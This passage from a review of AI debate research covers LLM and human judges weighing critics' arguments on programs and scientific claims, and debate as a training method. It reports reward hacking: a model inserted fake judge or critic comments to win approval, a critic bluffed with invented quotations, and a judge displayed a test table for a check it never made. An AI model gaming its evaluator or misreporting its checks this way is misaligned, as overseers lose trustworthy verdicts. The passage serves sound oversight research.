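| Qwen3-4B | 61% | 67% | 25% | 53% |

The two weakest judges checked much less once a critic had spoken. They treated its statement as testimony, summarising it and moving on. They resemble the disciple in Goldman's example, whose agreement adds nothing to the guru's word. No human reviewer confirmed the labels, but a few doubtful labels could not explain a fall from 82% to 31%.

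In one programming task, a critic's objection led the judge to run a check that exposed a faulty program. The program had to build a tree, a branching network of nodes, in which the sizes of all the subtrees added up to a requested total. Without a critic, the judge, Qwen3.5-35B, ran through the sample inputs and approved the program. The critic pointed out that a tree with *n* nodes must have a total of at least 2*n* − 1, while the program accepted any total of at least *n*. The judge then tried three nodes with a requested total of 3, a case neither debater had tested. It rejected the program after finding that it would build a tree with a total of 5.

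In another task, a program printed 4 instead of 1 for an input of 0. The critic identified this input but was wrong about what the program would print. The judge, gpt-oss-20B, wrote a neat table of test cases in which the program had a special rule for 0. No such rule existed, but the judge approved the program with 99% confidence. A judge's explanation is displayed reasoning too, and anyone who read that table without reading the program would have thought the judge had checked it.

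Checking can also produce false objections. In one debate, the judge, Qwen3.5-35B, rejected a correct program that both debaters had accepted. It described a bug that would arise if a variable were −1, overlooking the line just above that ruled this out. Elasky and colleagues suspected the problem came from instructing the judge to be sceptical and construct its own test, so they tried simpler instructions. They also tested a stronger judge, the same model as the debaters.

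| Judge | Instructions | Macro-F1, consultancy | Macro-F1, debate | Gain from debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | Original | 0.692 | 0.833 | 14.0 points |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Simpler | 0.774 | 0.847 | 7.3 points |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Original | 0.805 | 0.837 | 3.3 points |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Simpler | 0.820 | 0.839 | 1.9 points (not significant) |

Simpler instructions hardly changed debate scores but raised consultancy scores. Half the original gain for this pair came from instructions that had handicapped the judge when it heard only one side, so the remaining 7.3 points are a better estimate of the critic's contribution. However, the simpler instructions lowered gpt-oss-20B's scores in every condition.

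Rebuttals added nothing measurable. For the successful pairs, judges that saw only the answer and the critic's first statement reached the same verdict as judges that saw the full debate in 94% to 99% of cases. Adding a second consultant, which solved the same problem independently and defended its own solution, made no significant difference with the larger Qwen judge and lowered the smaller one's macro-F1 by 5.6 points.

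This is only weak evidence against the theory that a long exchange can narrow a dispute to a step the judge can check. One input that makes a program fail is enough to show that the program is wrong, so the dispute often needed no further narrowing. For problems of this kind, one independent critique is the sensible choice.

### People as judges

Carro and colleagues tested people on claims about ten scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror-image molecules. People couldn't check these claims by running anything. For each of 100 narrower questions, the researchers wrote one true statement and one false one. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended an assigned statement for three turns of up to 100 words. The experiments had 507 participants in total.

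Participants first gave their general view of the topic, for example whether anyone had built an aircraft that could fly reliably faster than sound. The researchers wanted about half to start with the true view and half with the false one, so if one group was larger, they removed people from it at random. Participants then chose between the two specific statements, read a debate or questioned a consultant, and chose again.

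Among the 92 people who only read a debate, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among the 80 who talked to a consultant, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. The reported percentages also show who changed their minds.

| | Wrong at first, then switched to the right answer | Right at first, then switched to the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 19 of 54 (35%) | 4 of 38 (11%) |
| Consultancy | 16 of 39 (41%) | 18 of 41 (44%) |

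Consultants were persuasive whichever statement they defended, so people changed their minds often but were no more accurate. Their average confidence still rose from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale. Debate changed people's minds less often, but mostly toward the correct statement.

The 16-point improvement with debate is significant (*p* = 0.028 after correction for multiple tests), although only 23 people changed their answers. It is also probably larger than the typical effect, because the debate group started unusually low and accuracy rose by only 11 and 4 points in two other groups (127 and 105 people) that read debates in the same way before discussing them. Across all 324 people, accuracy rose from 48% to 59%, with 58 people correcting a mistake and 25 abandoning a right answer. A gain of about 10 points is a safer estimate than 16, and the larger sample makes it more certain that there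 is a gain at all.

The comparison with consultancy provides weaker evidence. The final accuracies of 57.6% and 48.8% differ by 9 points, give or take 15. The changes in each group's accuracy differ by 19 points, give or take 17, a range that only just excludes zero.

Discussion after the debate made people more confident but no more accurate. In the group of 127, accuracy was 63.0% before they talked and 62.2% afterwards. Majority voting worked better. When the researchers put participants who had read the same debate into groups of three and took each group's majority verdict, accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. Weighting the votes by confidence gave 65.3%.

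These debaters had no training in winning debates, and they came from a model trained to be truthful. A debater that had learned to defend false statements well might have reduced or reversed the gain.

### Models as judges of the same claims

The same debates did little for most language models. Without any special instructions, the larger models already knew most of the answers.

| Judge | Accuracy before the debate | Accuracy after the debate |
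|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Of these changes, only GPT-5.2's gain and Gemma's steep drop are statistically significant. Consultancy was no better for Claude Sonnet 4, lowering its accuracy from 84.4% to 76.6%.

To imitate people with mistaken views, Carro and colleagues also told models which general belief to hold. This lowered average accuracy before a debate to about 50%, as intended, but it made it hard to tell why a model kept its view afterward. The researchers had told each model to answer sincerely from the assigned point of view and to revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A model that kept its view might have been unconvinced by the debate, or it might have been following the instruction to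 answer from that view.

After a debate, Claude Sonnet 4 stuck to its assigned belief more often. Its accuracy rose from 91% to 93% when the belief was true and fell from 13% to 8% when it was false. Overall accuracy rose significantly for Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 50% to 60%, and for GPT-4o, from 54% to 61%. The paper's title, which says that weaker AI models don't correct their judgments through debate, is too strong for Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o.

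Panels of models did no better than single judges in most cases. When copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, 54% of those in the minority gave in, compared with 5% of those in the majority. Panelists that started with the right answer tended to abandon it more often than panelists that started with the wrong answer switched to the right one. But discussion improved the results of seven-member panels that mixed different models and assigned personalities, from 58% to 64%.

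### Why the results for model judges differ

The experiments on programs and puzzles and those on scientific claims both asked whether debate helps AI judges, but they differed in four ways.

| | Programs and puzzles | Scientific claims |
|---|---|---|
| Task | The judge can test the answer against the problem | The judge can only compare the claim with what it already believes |
| Critic | Free to agree or disagree | Always assigned to oppose |
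| Judge | Weaker than the debaters, with no assigned belief | Often knows the answer already, or has instructions to hold a belief |
| Baseline | A judge that has heard only the proposer | The same judge before the debate, and a consultant assigned to either side |

The task probably explains much of the difference. When a critic gives a judge an input on which a program fails, the judge can confirm the failure by tracing the program. The judge has no such test when a debater says that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. A person who didn't know this may learn it from the debate, much as judges who couldn't see a passage learned from quotations, but a model that already knew it gains nothing and might be persuaded that it is false.

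The critic's freedom to agree is just as important. With the larger Qwen models, the critic disagreed with 73% of wrong solutions and 5% of right ones, so an objection alone multiplied the odds of an error by about 15. When researchers assign an opponent to every claim, an objection always appears, so its presence has a likelihood ratio of 1, and the judge has to rely entirely on the quality of the arguments. In the payment case, the second agent should therefore find out whether the company allowed the third agent to endorse the diagnosis.

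The choice of baseline also affects how large a gain looks. A judge that has just heard a one-sided case is usually too lenient, so a critic has an obvious error to correct, while a model that is already 85% or 90% accurate without hearing any arguments has little room to improve.

### Training systems by debate

Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way to train AI systems, but most of the experiments above used debaters that had not been trained this way. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), by Arnesen, Rein and Michael, is an early exception. Its models learned by debating copies of themselves. The judge became more accurate as the debaters grew stronger, which did not happen with consultancy.

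In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) later tested whether debate can prevent the problem Zhou found, in which a model learns to satisfy its AI judge without becoming more accurate. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics, with rewards from Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a weaker judge that didn't change during training. In the baseline, the judge saw only the solution. In debate, the model being trained also learned to act as a critic, and its reward as critic rose the more often the judge rejected the solution, whether or not the solution was right.

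In the baseline, the judge's approval kept rising while accuracy peaked and then fell. The model learned to insert comments written as if by the judge or the critic. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments by the time training was 30% complete, and nearly all did later. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

With a critic, the judge's verdicts kept tracking the truth for much longer, and the model's accuracy stayed close to its peak of 74.7%. The baseline reached 72.6% and a model rewarded directly for right answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between them. The lasting accuracy matters more than the two extra points, because a developer with no answer key can't tell when to stop training. However, the team also cut the learning rate to a quarter for debate, and only half of each batch trained the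 model to solve problems. Slower learning may also have delayed the discovery of tricks that fool the judge.

Training didn't make the critic honest. One version of its instructions told it to confirm correct solutions, but the reward for rejections outweighed this, and by the end of training it rarely conceded anything. It pointed out steps that the solver had skipped, but it also quibbled about the wording of problems. In early trials without a word limit, its critiques kept getting longer, and the judge sided with it on almost every problem. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, though they also leave less room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think that debaters will learn to exploit the judge unless the rules restrain them.

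Wells and colleagues ran into this problem in a similar experiment in 2026. According to Kenton and colleagues, the proposer became more accurate at mathematics, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections. Kenton and colleagues think their own results differed partly because Wells and colleagues used easier problems. The starting model could already solve most of those problems, which they think led Wells and colleagues to restrict how much it could reason before answering.

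Debate can train a proposer to be more accurate even while the critic is fooling the judge, though the judge's verdicts may then be a poor guide to whether a particular answer is right. Suppose a judge at first accepts 90% of right solutions and 50% of wrong ones, and spurious critiques bring these rates down to 40% and 20%. Right solutions are still accepted more often, by 20 percentage points, so training still favours accuracy. But anyone who relied on the verdicts would now lose 60% of the right solutions. A rejection would also be only weak evidence that a solution was wrong, since right solutions would be rejected 0.75 times as often as wrong ones, up from 0.2 times.

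Rebuttals also seem more useful in training than in a single judgment. Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting it to fewer than 50 words. The critic then bluffed, inventing quotations from the solution and putting its accusations in capital letters. Letting the solver reply kept the judge more accurate, even though the replies were also full of capitals and accusations. The final accuracy nearly matched that of an ordinary debate with the normal judge. When the judge was not weakened, letting the solver reply did not help.

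In a final experiment, the team used the answer key to reward the critic for bringing the judge to the correct verdict. The critic learned to classify solutions accurately as right or wrong when that was its only task. It learned much more slowly to convince the judge of the truth, perhaps because the judge was hard to sway or its votes were noisy. An opponent in the payment case might likewise know that the diagnosis is wrong and fail to persuade the second agent. The opponent would have a better chance if it cited the log entries for the two single-process runs, which the second agent can open itself.
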